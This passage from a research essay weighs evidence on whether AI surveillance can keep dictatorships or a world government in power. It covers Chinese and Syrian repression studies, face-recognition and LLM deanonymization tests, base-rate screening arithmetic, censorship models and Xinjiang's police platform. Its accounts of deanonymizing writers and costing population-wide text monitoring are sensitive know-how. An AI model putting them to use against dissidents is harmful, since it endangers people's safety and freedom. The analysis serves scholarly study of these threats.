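The police in the early group may already have been unusually keen, because Xu identified the group from a list of prefectures that the Ministry of Public Security had commended for their work on the project. The prisoner figures come from human rights organisations and miss many cases. They also measure arrests, and nobody knows how many of those arrested would have organised a protest.

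By 2017 the pilot counties again had about as many political prisoners as other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have detained most active dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but cannot tell which explanation is right. A ruler would be much safer in the first case.

Xu also suggests that a government that can stop protests early will rely less on soldiers and so face less danger of a military takeover. That would ease the guardianship dilemma, but Xu leaves the idea for others to test.

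### Internet access and killing in Syria

In a civil war, a government can use the same kind of information to choose whom to kill. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, compared internet access in different parts of Syria with government killings, separating targeted killings from indiscriminate ones. The government controlled the main internet provider, so it could leave a region connected and monitor it, or cut it off.

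Targeted killings made up a larger share of all killings where people had better internet access. In an early version of the work, Gohdes (2014) estimated that about one in four killings in regions with full access was targeted. Where the government restricted access, the opposition found it harder to organise, but the government also lost information about whom to target, and its violence became less selective.

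In a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief summarising a later book on the subject, Gohdes reported that online surveillance mattered less where the government already had its own people on the ground, which suggests that it partly replaced informers. Iran's week-long internet shutdown in November 2019 helped to conceal security forces' mass violence against protesters.

The Syrian government often timed internet shutdowns to accompany military offensives. A planned offensive could therefore explain both the shutdown and the indiscriminate killing, even if surveillance made no difference to either. Shutdowns also make it harder to document how someone died, and without those details a targeted killing may look indiscriminate.

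Precise violence did not keep Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in power. Rebels overthrew his government in December 2024, after an offensive that lasted less than two weeks.

### Whether digital repression prolongs regimes

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) covers dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. Its index of digital repression combines experts' ratings of six practices, including monitoring social media, filtering websites and shutting down the internet, so it measures much more than surveillance.

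Ratings of this kind can create a false result. When protesters overthrew Tunisia's dictator early in 2011, digital repression fell, and the experts gave the country a low score for that year. Comparing scores and protests within the same year would make low repression look like a cause of the protests, when it was a result of them. Frantz and colleagues avoided this by using the previous year's score. They also focused on changes within each dictatorship and controlled for its technical capacity, its population and the leader's time in office.

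"The Digital Dictators," a 2020 article in Foreign Affairs, found that more digital repression lowered the risk of protest. In Cambodia, for instance, the government temporarily blocked Facebook in 2013 and set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet in 2014. Anti-government protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. The government had also used brute force against the protesters, so it is unclear how much the digital measures contributed to the decline.

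Kling's *1984 finally has arrived* quotes an essay in which the same three researchers argue that citizens who expect surveillance change their behaviour before the regime uses any physical repression. Their statistics make it seem less likely that this effect replaces violence, since dictatorships that increased digital repression also used more torture and imprisonment. The rise in arrests reported by Xu and the targeted killings reported by Gohdes fit the same pattern.

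The evidence on how long regimes last is much weaker. Dictatorships with more digital repression tended to survive longer, but the difference was small and Frantz and colleagues could not distinguish it from chance. Regimes fall so rarely that a useful effect could go undetected in 17 years of data. Suppose regimes with little digital repression fall at a rate of 5% a year and regimes with a lot of it at 4%. Over 500 combined years of rule in each group, one would expect 25 collapses in the first group and 20 in the second, and chance could easily produce a gap that size. Yet the lower rate would raise the median lifespan of a regime from about 14 years to about 17.

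Newer data could give a clearer answer. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein 2025) covers 2005 to 2024, including seven years that Frantz and colleagues did not have.

### What fewer protests are worth to a ruler

Protest has become a greater danger to dictatorships. Frantz and colleagues report that coups ended about a third of the regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, while protests ended 16%. From 2001 to 2017, coups accounted for only 9% and protests for 23%. Elections ended as many regimes as protests did, and mass protests led to many of those elections.

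These figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer a regime would last if surveillance prevented some of the protests that bring regimes down. The table starts from the 14-year median lifespan that Geddes and colleagues found and holds every other danger constant.

| What surveillance prevents | Median lifespan of a regime |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 years |
| A quarter of falls through protest | 15 years |
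| Half of falls through protest | 16 years |
| All falls through protest | 18 years |
| All falls through protest or elections | 26 years |

A reduction of a quarter, the size of the effect in *AI-tocracy*, would thus keep a typical regime in power for about one more year. That estimate is generous, because most of the incidents in the Chinese data did not threaten anyone's hold on power. When one prefecture has a riot, the government can send police from others, but it cannot do this when every city rises up at once. China had no such crisis during the years of the study.

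Surveillance could protect a ruler much more if it also prevented coups, which removed most of the leaders in Svolik's count. None of these studies measured whether surveillance makes generals or officials more loyal.

### Whether surveillance removes discontent or hides it

Xu's results suggest that surveillance reduces unrest while hiding discontent, or even adding to it, because a government that arrests organisers and lets welfare fall behind gives people no new reason to like it. Xu did not measure what people thought of the government, but other researchers have tried to find out by asking them.

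In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu compared digital surveillance with surveillance by human informers and found that both discouraged people from taking part in politics. Xu tested this conclusion with a national survey and evidence from the aftermath of the 2015 explosion in the port city of Tianjin. Xu expects that governments can expand digital surveillance quickly without much resistance because it feels less intrusive than informers.

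People may object more to surveillance once they learn that the state uses it for political control. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China. Chen and Zhan asked about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places, and told some respondents that the state used such tools for political control. They argue that people weigh the benefits of each measure against its risks instead of accepting or rejecting surveillance as a whole.

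Such surveys are hard to interpret in a dictatorship. Someone who has just read that the state uses surveillance against its opponents may dislike it more, but also has more reason to tell a stranger that they approve. Randomly assigning information to respondents does not remove this problem.

The effect of surveillance may also wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, argue that people who feel watched regulate their own behaviour and monitor one another, but comply less over time as they get used to the cameras and learn what they can do without punishment. This would fit Xu's suggestion that dissidents learned to hide, and it would mean that installing the system once might not be enough to keep a population compliant.

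The best evidence on effects that last decades comes from research on the Stasi's informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared places on either side of East German administrative borders, where people lived in similar conditions but the density of informers differed. Long after reunification, people in the more heavily watched places trusted one another and public institutions less and had lower incomes.

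Some of that distrust may have arisen after the regime fell, when East Germans could read their files and learn who had informed on them. If the distrust began earlier, it could have helped the regime by making people less able to organise, even as it made the country poorer. Digital surveillance might do less of this damage, because cameras do not require people to inform on their friends.

### Preference falsification and sudden revolt

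The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's real opinions because of social or political pressure. In a 1991 article, Kuran used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part. Citizens could not tell how many others shared their real opinions.

Punishing people for their opinions gives everyone else a reason to hide theirs. Xu describes how the Venezuelan government circulated a list of several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez in 2004. Those identified as opponents then earned 5% less, and fewer of them had jobs.

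In Kuran's model, each person has a threshold, which is the amount of opposition they must see before they will join it. Suppose ten people in a town have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 protesters. One person protests alone and nobody follows. If someone with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly braver and their threshold falls to 1, they join the first protester. A third person then joins those two, a fourth joins those three, and so on until all ten are protesting.

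Studies like *AI-tocracy* measure visible unrest, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer lasting stability from them. If one person in a town of ten protests, the other nine may be content, or they may be discontented but quiet. The protest count would be the same in either case until the discontented people revolted.

Surveillance helps the police in such a town arrest the lone protester, so the others never see anyone to join. It also raises everyone's threshold by making protest more dangerous. Neither effect reduces the other nine people's discontent. If something then reduces everyone's fear at once, such as a sign that soldiers will not shoot, many thresholds fall together, and the revolt can be larger than the protests that surveillance prevented.

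A government that prevents all protests may also lose an early warning of local grievances and have to learn about them in some other way. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government learn what its local officials are doing. Small protests can prompt it to replace a corrupt mayor or drop an unpopular tax.

Hidden discontent does not make revolt inevitable. Nobody can observe beforehand how many others must protest before each person will join, so Kuran's model explains sudden revolts better than it predicts them. A town can also have only one protester for generations, and if the police always arrest that person before anyone joins, the rest may never protest. North Korea has gone more than 70 years without a successful revolt, whatever its people privately think.

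AI could change this if it revealed opinions that people hide, as Amodei expects. The ruler would then know how close the country was to revolt, while its citizens still would not. But Xu notes that repression may teach people to hide their opinions better, which would also make them harder for software to detect. Even a perfect list of the discontented could be too long to act on. In the town of ten, a ruler can jail the one person who protests alone, but jailing the nine who are waiting for somebody else to start would remove most of the workforce.

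## Tests of how well machines can find a challenger

Laboratory tests can measure how often surveillance software picks out the right person, because the testers know the right answers in advance. Field studies count protests and arrests, which don't show how accurate the software was. In the tests, identifying a person from a face is much easier than identifying the author of anonymous writing, and both are easier than predicting what somebody will do.

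### Recognising a face

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. In its one-to-many test, an algorithm compares a photograph with a gallery of up to 12 million people and either names somebody or finds no match. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the competing companies, gives results for a gallery of 12 million mugshots. The best algorithm failed to find 0.12% of the people who were in the gallery and, at the same setting, wrongly named somebody in 0.3% of searches for people who weren't in it.

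Accuracy on mugshots has been about this high for years. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported a success rate of 99.88% in February 2023. There was more room to improve on harder photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company that ranked first in most categories in August 2026, says it cut its errors in matching visa photographs with pictures taken at borders by more than 40% from its 2025 entry.

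Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 0.65% of people when false alarms were limited to 0.3%, but only 0.13% when it could always offer its best guess for a human to check. An operator who wants fewer misses has to accept more false alarms or pay someone to sort through them.

A world government would need a far larger gallery. If every comparison carries the same chance of a false match, a 0.3% chance of a false match across 12 million comparisons implies about two false matches in each search of 8 billion people. Police could probably rule these out if they also knew which city the photograph came from.

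Many algorithms are much less accurate than the leaders. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers a March 2026 test in which algorithms judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th at best among more than 350 entries, on pairs of border photographs. It missed about 1.1% of true matches at a setting that allowed one false match per million comparisons of different people. At that setting, comparing one face with everyone in the world would produce about 8,000 false matches.

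Street cameras also take worse pictures than police photographers. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributed the remaining errors largely to ageing, injury and poor images, and its 2020 report cautioned that the low error rates depended on image quality. Protesters can make the images worse, and in Hong Kong they used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against the cameras. A ruler could therefore expect results closest to the mugshot tests at checkpoints, where people have to stop and face the camera.

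### Identifying an anonymous writer

Language models have made it much cheaper to work out who wrote something. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent with web access on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked the agent to identify the users. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

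In a larger test, the system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

Larger pools of candidates protected people less than one might expect. At a looser setting, where 90% of its answers were right, the system found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would find 27% among 100 million, though nobody has tested it at that size.

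How much people write makes a bigger difference, and somebody who posts once and then stops is still hard to find. The researchers also took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts into two accounts, and tried to match the accounts again. With 90% of their matches correct, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both accounts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

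Success rates would probably be lower in real use, because people who link an account to their own name may never have cared about anonymity and may reveal more than a dissident would, even after researchers remove the obvious clues. A more realistic test used partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists. The agent gave names for 11 of the 33, and 9 of those appeared correct, but the researchers had to judge this themselves because there was no answer key. Lermen and colleagues also cite work in which the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

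A government often has easier ways to identify a writer. If it controls the internet provider, as Syria's did, it may be able to look up the account holder. The new ability is therefore most useful against people who write from abroad or hide their connection.

To compile Amodei's list of secret opponents, software would have to infer opinions as well as names. Lermen and colleagues cite a system that inferred personal attributes from pseudonymous posts with 85–92% accuracy. Earlier research of this kind covered traits such as location, occupation and income, which people mention in passing and have little reason to hide. People under a dictatorship, however, take care to conceal disloyalty. Even if software could judge loyalty with 90% accuracy, it would misjudge 800 million of the world's 8 billion people.

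### Predicting rebellion

When the police arrest a suspect before anything happens, nobody can test the prediction that the suspect was dangerous, because nobody learns what that person would have done. A system that treats each arrest as a success will learn to predict whom the police arrest. Xu's figures on arrests in Chinese counties also don't show what the people arrested would have done.

Forecasting where unrest will break out is easier than forecasting who will rebel, because trouble somewhere in a city is much more common than rebellion by any particular resident, and newspapers report it. Beraja and colleagues' data cover 9,267 incidents over seven years. China has about 330 prefectures, so the average prefecture had an incident on roughly 1.1% of days at most. A forecast of no unrest anywhere on any day would be correct about 99% of the time but useless to the police. To judge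 forecasts of rare events, a ruler needs to know how many of the alarms were right and how many events had no alarm.

Small incidents are also a poor guide to revolutions, so a model trained on wage disputes may have learned little about uprisings like those of 1989. According to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, protests in China against pandemic lockdowns grew over months in 2022 despite heavy online censorship and surveillance, and ended with direct criticism of the national leadership. Officials may have predicted the protests and failed to stop them, so the episode is better evidence about prevention than about prediction.

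### When almost nobody is plotting

Suppose 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people, or one in 100,000, are plotting against a world government, and a test flags 99% of plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 79,200 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, so only about 1% of those flagged would be plotters. It would miss the other 800 plotters.

The government could put everyone flagged through a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, about 78,400 plotters and 8,000 innocent people would still be flagged, so 91% of those flagged would be plotters. But the number of plotters who escape would double to about 1,600.

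Two real tests would rarely be so independent, because some innocent people, such as a novelist researching a coup or a plotter's sister, could look suspicious to any system that reads messages and records meetings. The table shows the results if the second test repeats more of the first one's mistakes but still catches 99% of the plotters it checks.

| Innocent people from the first test whom the second also flags | Innocent people still flagged | Share of those flagged who are plotters |
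|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 8,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 80,000 | 49% |
| 10% | 800,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 4 million | 2% |

A second AI model that reads the same messages may belong near the bottom of the table. Searching someone's house would probably do better, because it could find evidence that was not in the messages, but it takes more time and requires a person to do it.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on Lermen and colleagues' estimate that their system would still find 9% of identifiable writers, with 90% of its answers right, if only one writer in 10,000 had a match to find. To do that, it could name the wrong person for only about one in a million of the writers who had no match. The researchers tested about 5,000 such writers, far too few to measure so low a rate. Even if the system made no mistakes with those 5,000, its true error rate could be as high as 0.06%, and then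 only about 1.5% of its answers would be right.

### A ruler who does not fear backlash

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that every autocrat who uses such tests faces a "calibration dilemma", a choice between angering innocent people and missing real challengers. In their example, a test with 99% accuracy screens a million people, ten of whom are threats, and flags thousands who are harmless. They conclude that better AI can only shift the problem and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

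The mathematics does not support that much. No test is perfect, but independent checks can remove nearly all the false alarms, and such checks are possible even when the events are rare. Their case depends more on two other arguments. The first is that people change their behaviour once they know what a system looks for. The second is that local officials distort the data to please their superiors, hiding unrest when the centre wants stability and exaggerating threats when it wants vigilance. These distortions could corrupt a second check as well as the first.

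They also expect false alarms to overwhelm the security services. But spending a whole working day on each of the 8 million people in the example would occupy about 37,000 analysts for a year. The Stasi had 91,000 full-time staff in a country of about 16 million. A world government that repeated the test every month would need about 440,000 analysts, still far fewer per person than the Stasi employed.

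The article's main example of backlash is China's pandemic health code, which rated each person green, yellow or red and could confine those rated red to their homes. Some people got red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Nationwide protests broke out that November, and the government dropped most restrictions in December. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between strict and loose control "threshold whiplash".

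This example only partly fits their theory. The officials in Henan misused the system deliberately, and making it more accurate would not prevent that. Most of the anger in 2022 was about lockdowns, which confined people whether or not the software had made a mistake. The government later detained some of the protesters and remained in power.

Mistakes may not always cause a backlash. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises a paper in which Zirui Yang argues that when censors also delete harmless material, people come to see censorship as normal. Losing a post is much less serious than being arrested, so the argument may not apply to harsher measures.

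A ruler who did not fear backlash could instead arrest anyone whom either of the two tests flagged. If the tests' errors were independent, this would miss only about 8 of the 80,000 plotters instead of 800, but it would also lead to the arrest of about 16 million innocent people. Bostrom imagined a frightened public accepting a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter, which is about the ratio that a single test gives here. The calibration dilemma is therefore much weaker for such a ruler, who can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

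False alarms would still be a problem for the ruler. If the single test ran every month and its mistakes were independent from month to month, an innocent person would have about an 11% chance of arrest within ten years. Obeying would then protect people less, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out. Some of the ruler's own staff would be arrested too. Each test that flagged 0.2% of innocent people would remove about 2,000 loyal members from a force of a million, and the rest would notice. A ruler with automated enforcers would have less to fear from this.

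Missed plotters could endanger even a ruler whom nobody dared to hate openly. Suppose the 80,000 plotters work in 16,000 groups of five, and the members of each group hide equally well, so the test either catches or misses the whole group. A 1% miss rate would leave 160 groups free. Arresting everyone flagged by either test would leave only one or two groups, if the tests really were independent, but a single group inside the palace could be enough to overthrow the ruler.

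When surveillance failed to deter people in Iran, the government survived, but it had to rely on people willing to shoot. It had installed AI cameras to catch women breaking the dress code, and women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. By Anastasopoulos and Lian's account, the government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

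### How repression spoils the data

Censorship software learns from what people write, and frightened people write less of what it is meant to detect. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested it by scoring 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Using the company's model made the test much closer to real censorship than using one built in a university.

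Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that an AI model's accuracy fell as repression increased, especially in political crises. Adding more data from censored platforms hardly helped. Accuracy improved significantly when the model also learned from Chinese-language posts on Twitter, where people discussed similar subjects more freely.

The failure in crises matters most to a ruler. A model can work well for years on ordinary posts and then fail when people suddenly start using language that nobody had dared to use before. Kuran describes people who would join a revolt once others did. Until then, they would have appeared satisfied, and the software would have been trained on their posts from that period.

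Data imported from foreign platforms also has limits. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, points out that people in China use puns and coded phrases that may not resemble anything on those platforms, and that foreigners hired to label such posts often miss the meaning. Human censors therefore still judge the ambiguous cases. Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist, takes some hope from this and cites the protesters of 2022 who held up blank sheets of paper.

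Law's opening example suggests that the blind spot can be short-lived. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Posts about it spread briefly on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed them, and one user's private joke about immortality never reached the colleague it was sent to. Nobody could have trained a model on that conversation beforehand. But a single topic is easier to block than a nationwide crisis that produces new slogans every hour.

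Deleting posts is also a different task from finding opponents. In *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined a censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Software that misjudges many individual posts could still reveal a good deal about someone from thousands of them.

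Newer language models may need fewer examples of dissent to recognize it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a model could learn to pick out a type of text, such as political criticism, from only a few samples. This would ease Yang's problem if the model had already been trained on plenty of uncensored writing, but a model trained on censored writing may start with the wrong associations. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained language software on the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike and on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two versions linked concepts such as democracy and collective action with very different adjectives. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, likewise warn that models trained on censored text are more likely to agree with the state.

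Censorship can also make a model fail at ordinary tasks. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Jennifer Pan tells Truex about asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek how to visit the Great Wall. When the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the whole conversation disappeared, including the ticket prices. A government could avoid this by giving its police an uncensored model and the public a censored one, but it would then have to trust the police with everything it had hidden from everyone else.

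A singleton would have no free country to get data from. One of Farrell's readers recalled an old joke that after communism conquered the world, the Soviets would keep Finland capitalist so that they would know what things cost. A singleton could likewise leave one region free, but that would give reformers an example to follow. It could also keep archives of free speech from before it took power, but these would become less useful over the decades as language and grievances changed.

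Recording private conversations would not necessarily solve the problem. People speak more openly at home because they think nobody else is listening. If everyone wore Bostrom's "freedom tag", they would learn to be as guarded at home as people already are on Weibo.

### What reading everything would cost

Suppose each person speaks and writes 16,000 words a day, a little under two hours of continuous talk. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 16,000 English words come to about 21,000 tokens. At that rate, the whole world would produce about 62 quadrillion tokens a year. The price of reading each token is much lower with small models than with the most capable ones, and the prices below are illustrative.

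| Price per million tokens | Cost per year for 8 billion people | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $6 billion | $0.78 |
| $1 | $62 billion | $7.80 |
| $10 | $620 billion | $78 |

Even the highest figure is below Bostrom's 2019 estimate of $140 per person, which also covered devices and staff. A Taiwanese defence institute that Law cites estimated that China spent about $198.5 billion on internal security in 2019, which is also roughly $140 per person.

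A model that read each day's words only once would miss many plots, because a sentence that seems harmless alone may look suspicious beside something said three weeks earlier. Rereading the past month every day would cost about thirty times as much, or roughly $1.9 trillion a year (about $230 per person) at $1 per million tokens. A ruler could save money by having a cheap model read everything and an expensive one read only what the first flagged. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, an AI investigation of all 8 million people in the base-rate example would cost at most about $32 million.

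These figures leave out the cost of recording and transcribing speech, and people would have to speak near a working microphone to be recorded. They also count only words that people produce. Pan notes that AI is greatly increasing the amount of text in the world, so nobody yet knows whether it will make sorting through information cheaper overall. If each person's AI agents wrote a hundred times as much as the person said, reading it all would cost a hundred times as much.

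A rich world government could therefore probably afford to read nearly everything, but it would have more trouble telling which statements were sincere.

### Self-censorship

A ruler may not need an accurate system if people believe it is accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether the guard is watching. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 90.4% of 523 respondents said they censored themselves at least somewhat. They did so to avoid deletion, the loss of an account or a police summons, among other reasons. They were more careful when reposting than when commenting.

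The survey cannot show how much of this silence surveillance caused. People might hold back a post because of the police, an employer or a relative. The figure also combines people who once softened a joke with people who never mention politics. Chen and Zhan's survey experiments avoided the first problem by randomly assigning the information participants received. But they measured opinions of surveillance rather than self-censorship, and people can disapprove of surveillance and still keep quiet.

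An experiment on self-censorship would have to randomly vary whether people believed someone was watching, then compare what they were willing to write. Researchers could tell volunteers that someone would read their comments, but they would struggle to reproduce the fear that matters most to a dictator, because they can't threaten the volunteers' families. A small effect in a laboratory would therefore not mean a small effect in a police state.

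Punishment and surveillance usually occur together outside the laboratory as well. Schneier and Penney wrote in May 2026 that American campus protests had gone silent after a government campaign of lawsuits, arrests, deportations and expulsions. They blame fear of such measures, though they acknowledge that reports also cite apathy and other causes. Even if fear explains most of the silence, students may have been reacting to what happened to their classmates rather than to the chance that someone was reading their messages.

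Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes. They cite a 2015 study of "algorithm aversion" by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people avoid relying on an algorithm after seeing it err. But choosing whether to take an algorithm's advice is very different from deciding whether to risk arrest. A camera that misses a masked protester may encourage others to wear masks, but if the system jails an innocent neighbour, people may decide to be even more careful.

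Self-censorship hides discontent from other citizens, which helps protect a ruler from mass revolt. But it also gives the software less text to analyze, and the film fans on Reddit became much harder to identify when they wrote less. A few officers who have known one another for twenty years can agree on a coup without posting anything, and their silence would look normal if everyone else were silent too.

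## Surveillance systems in use today

Several governments already run surveillance systems that cover whole populations, often with much cruder software than researchers test in laboratories. The best-documented system is in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The authorities there began a crackdown in late 2016. They used software to help decide whom to send to what they called political education camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people.

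### The Xinjiang police platform

Officials in Xinjiang use a phone app to communicate with a central system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app and reverse engineered it with the help of Cure53, a Berlin security company, for its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The researchers could reconstruct the tasks the app gave officials, but had no access to the central system or to anyone's records.

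Officials enter details into the platform that they collect during home visits and street checks, including a person's height, blood type, religion, bank account and car. Cameras, checkpoints and wifi scanners add data on people's movements, and some checkpoints also collect identifying numbers from people's phones without their knowledge. Drivers have to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, so the platform can compare the driver with the car's registered owner. It also uses data on electricity consumption and parcel deliveries.

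The platform mostly flags departures from routine. People can come under suspicion by using more electricity than usual, staying abroad too long or dropping off the phone network. The app lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Officials also investigate people whose relatives have started using a new phone number. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating any driver who is not the car's owner, but could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced analysis.

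Once the platform flags someone, a local official has to investigate. The official questions the person, picks an explanation from a menu and reports whether the police should look further. For high electricity use, the options include new appliances and renovation.

The Xinjiang Communist Party Committee's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) lists what officials did with the people the platform flagged in four southern prefectures during one week in June 2017. The Chinese government called the leaked papers "pure fabrication", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019).

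| What officials did | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |
| All people flagged | 24,412 | |

The Irish Times' *China Cables* points out that officials judged almost everyone the system flagged to be worth detaining. They detained 67%, and the share rises to 90% when it includes people they could not detain for the time being. If the system had been used to find a rare trait, such as plotting an attack, careful checks should have cleared most of the people it flagged. Officials probably either hardly checked or were looking for something much more common.

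The second explanation fits a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which gives a reason for each detention. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a woman whom the platform flagged for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Researchers called the number and reached her sister. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of the detentions, and did not accuse even those people of committing or planning violence. The program failed as a search for terrorists, but it may have worked as intended if its purpose was to punish religious practice and contact with foreigners.

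Some of the mistakes were indisputable. The Xinjiang Party Committee complained of phones registered under false names, people who had moved away, and dead people whose documents others were still using. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *The party's AI*, written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), that glitches also led early versions of the platform to wrongly classify some people as high-risk. Police had orders to follow the platform without question.

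In practice, they did not always do so. An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that, to meet arrest quotas, colleagues had detained drunkards and people they considered lazy and accused them of extremism. Later, exhausted officials made only cursory checks. If the platform lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in the fields and, if he said yes, record that everything was fine.

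The app logged officials' locations and scored their performance, but an invented answer would have looked the same on the form as an honest one. This one official's account does not show how common the practice was, but it suggests that the platform's records became less reliable, first when officials arrested people to meet quotas and later when they cleared people without checking.

The platform may have spread to another region. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that the company behind it built a similar system in Yinchuan, a city of nearly three million people, for about $43 million, or roughly $15 per resident. This excludes the cost of employing the officials who would have to respond to its alerts.

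### Cameras and courts in Chinese cities

China has more than 600 million street cameras, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. Shanghai's Pudong district connected at least 290,000 cameras to its "City Brain", a system that tracks about 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish violations. Ryan and colleagues found a 2023 procurement document in which one town in the district ordered software to recognise illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when crowds gathered, without defining how large or unusual a crowd had to be. The town's platform can pass alarms up to the district. A local news outlet reported in 2019 that the City Brain shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police.

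These systems can help the police find a known person quickly. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that cameras in Hangzhou recognised a fugitive on the street and officers arrested the person within 17 minutes. Police also traced protesters after the 2022 "White Paper" protests against pandemic lockdowns, including some who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, and warned them at home not to protest again.

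Most of what outsiders know about city systems comes from procurement documents, police announcements and state media. Governments have little reason to publicise mistakes in these sources, so it is unclear how often the crowd alarms are wrong or how many fugitives the cameras miss.

Software also influences what happens after an arrest. Shanghai's 206 System, built by the company iFlyTek, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts, and estimates how dangerous a suspect is. Two academics with inside access found that it considered more than 50 factors, including occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but not how accurate it was or what data it used, which made its errors very hard to challenge.

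A related system in Shanghai checks prosecutors' decisions. If the software recommends prosecution and a prosecutor wants to drop the case, the prosecutor has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior. This can make it harder for a sympathetic prosecutor to let a dissident go before trial. The software can hardly raise the conviction rate, because Chinese courts already convict 99.7% of defendants.

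### Zero Trust and the officials who disliked it

China has also tried using software to watch its own officials. Its Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases to find signs of embezzlement and nepotism. Chen reported in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (South China Morning Post, 2019) that the system had helped catch 8,721 officials even though it covered only 30 counties and cities, roughly 1% of the country's counties.

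People made the final decision in every case. In Futurism's *Did it work too well?*, a researcher who had worked on Zero Trust says the system was usually right but explained poorly how it reached its conclusions, so a person had to work closely with it. No independent test of its accuracy has been made public.

Local governments began to roll back Zero Trust, a system that monitored officials, in 2019, and Gunitsky suspects they did so because it worked too well. Officials could obstruct the system because the government relied on them to run it, whereas ordinary citizens in Xinjiang could not switch off the platform that watched them. Any ruler who hopes to prevent coups by monitoring enforcers faces the same serious problem.

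Their victory was only partial, because eight national agencies have since called for AI that looks for irregularities in public tenders, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. In one case in Zhejiang province, AI flagged suspicious bidding on several projects. Investigators then worked through the evidence and detained an official, who was sentenced to two and a half years. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a wider campaign that uses tools such as DeepSeek. Checking tenders may be easier to keep in place than comparing everyone's records because it threatens fewer officials.

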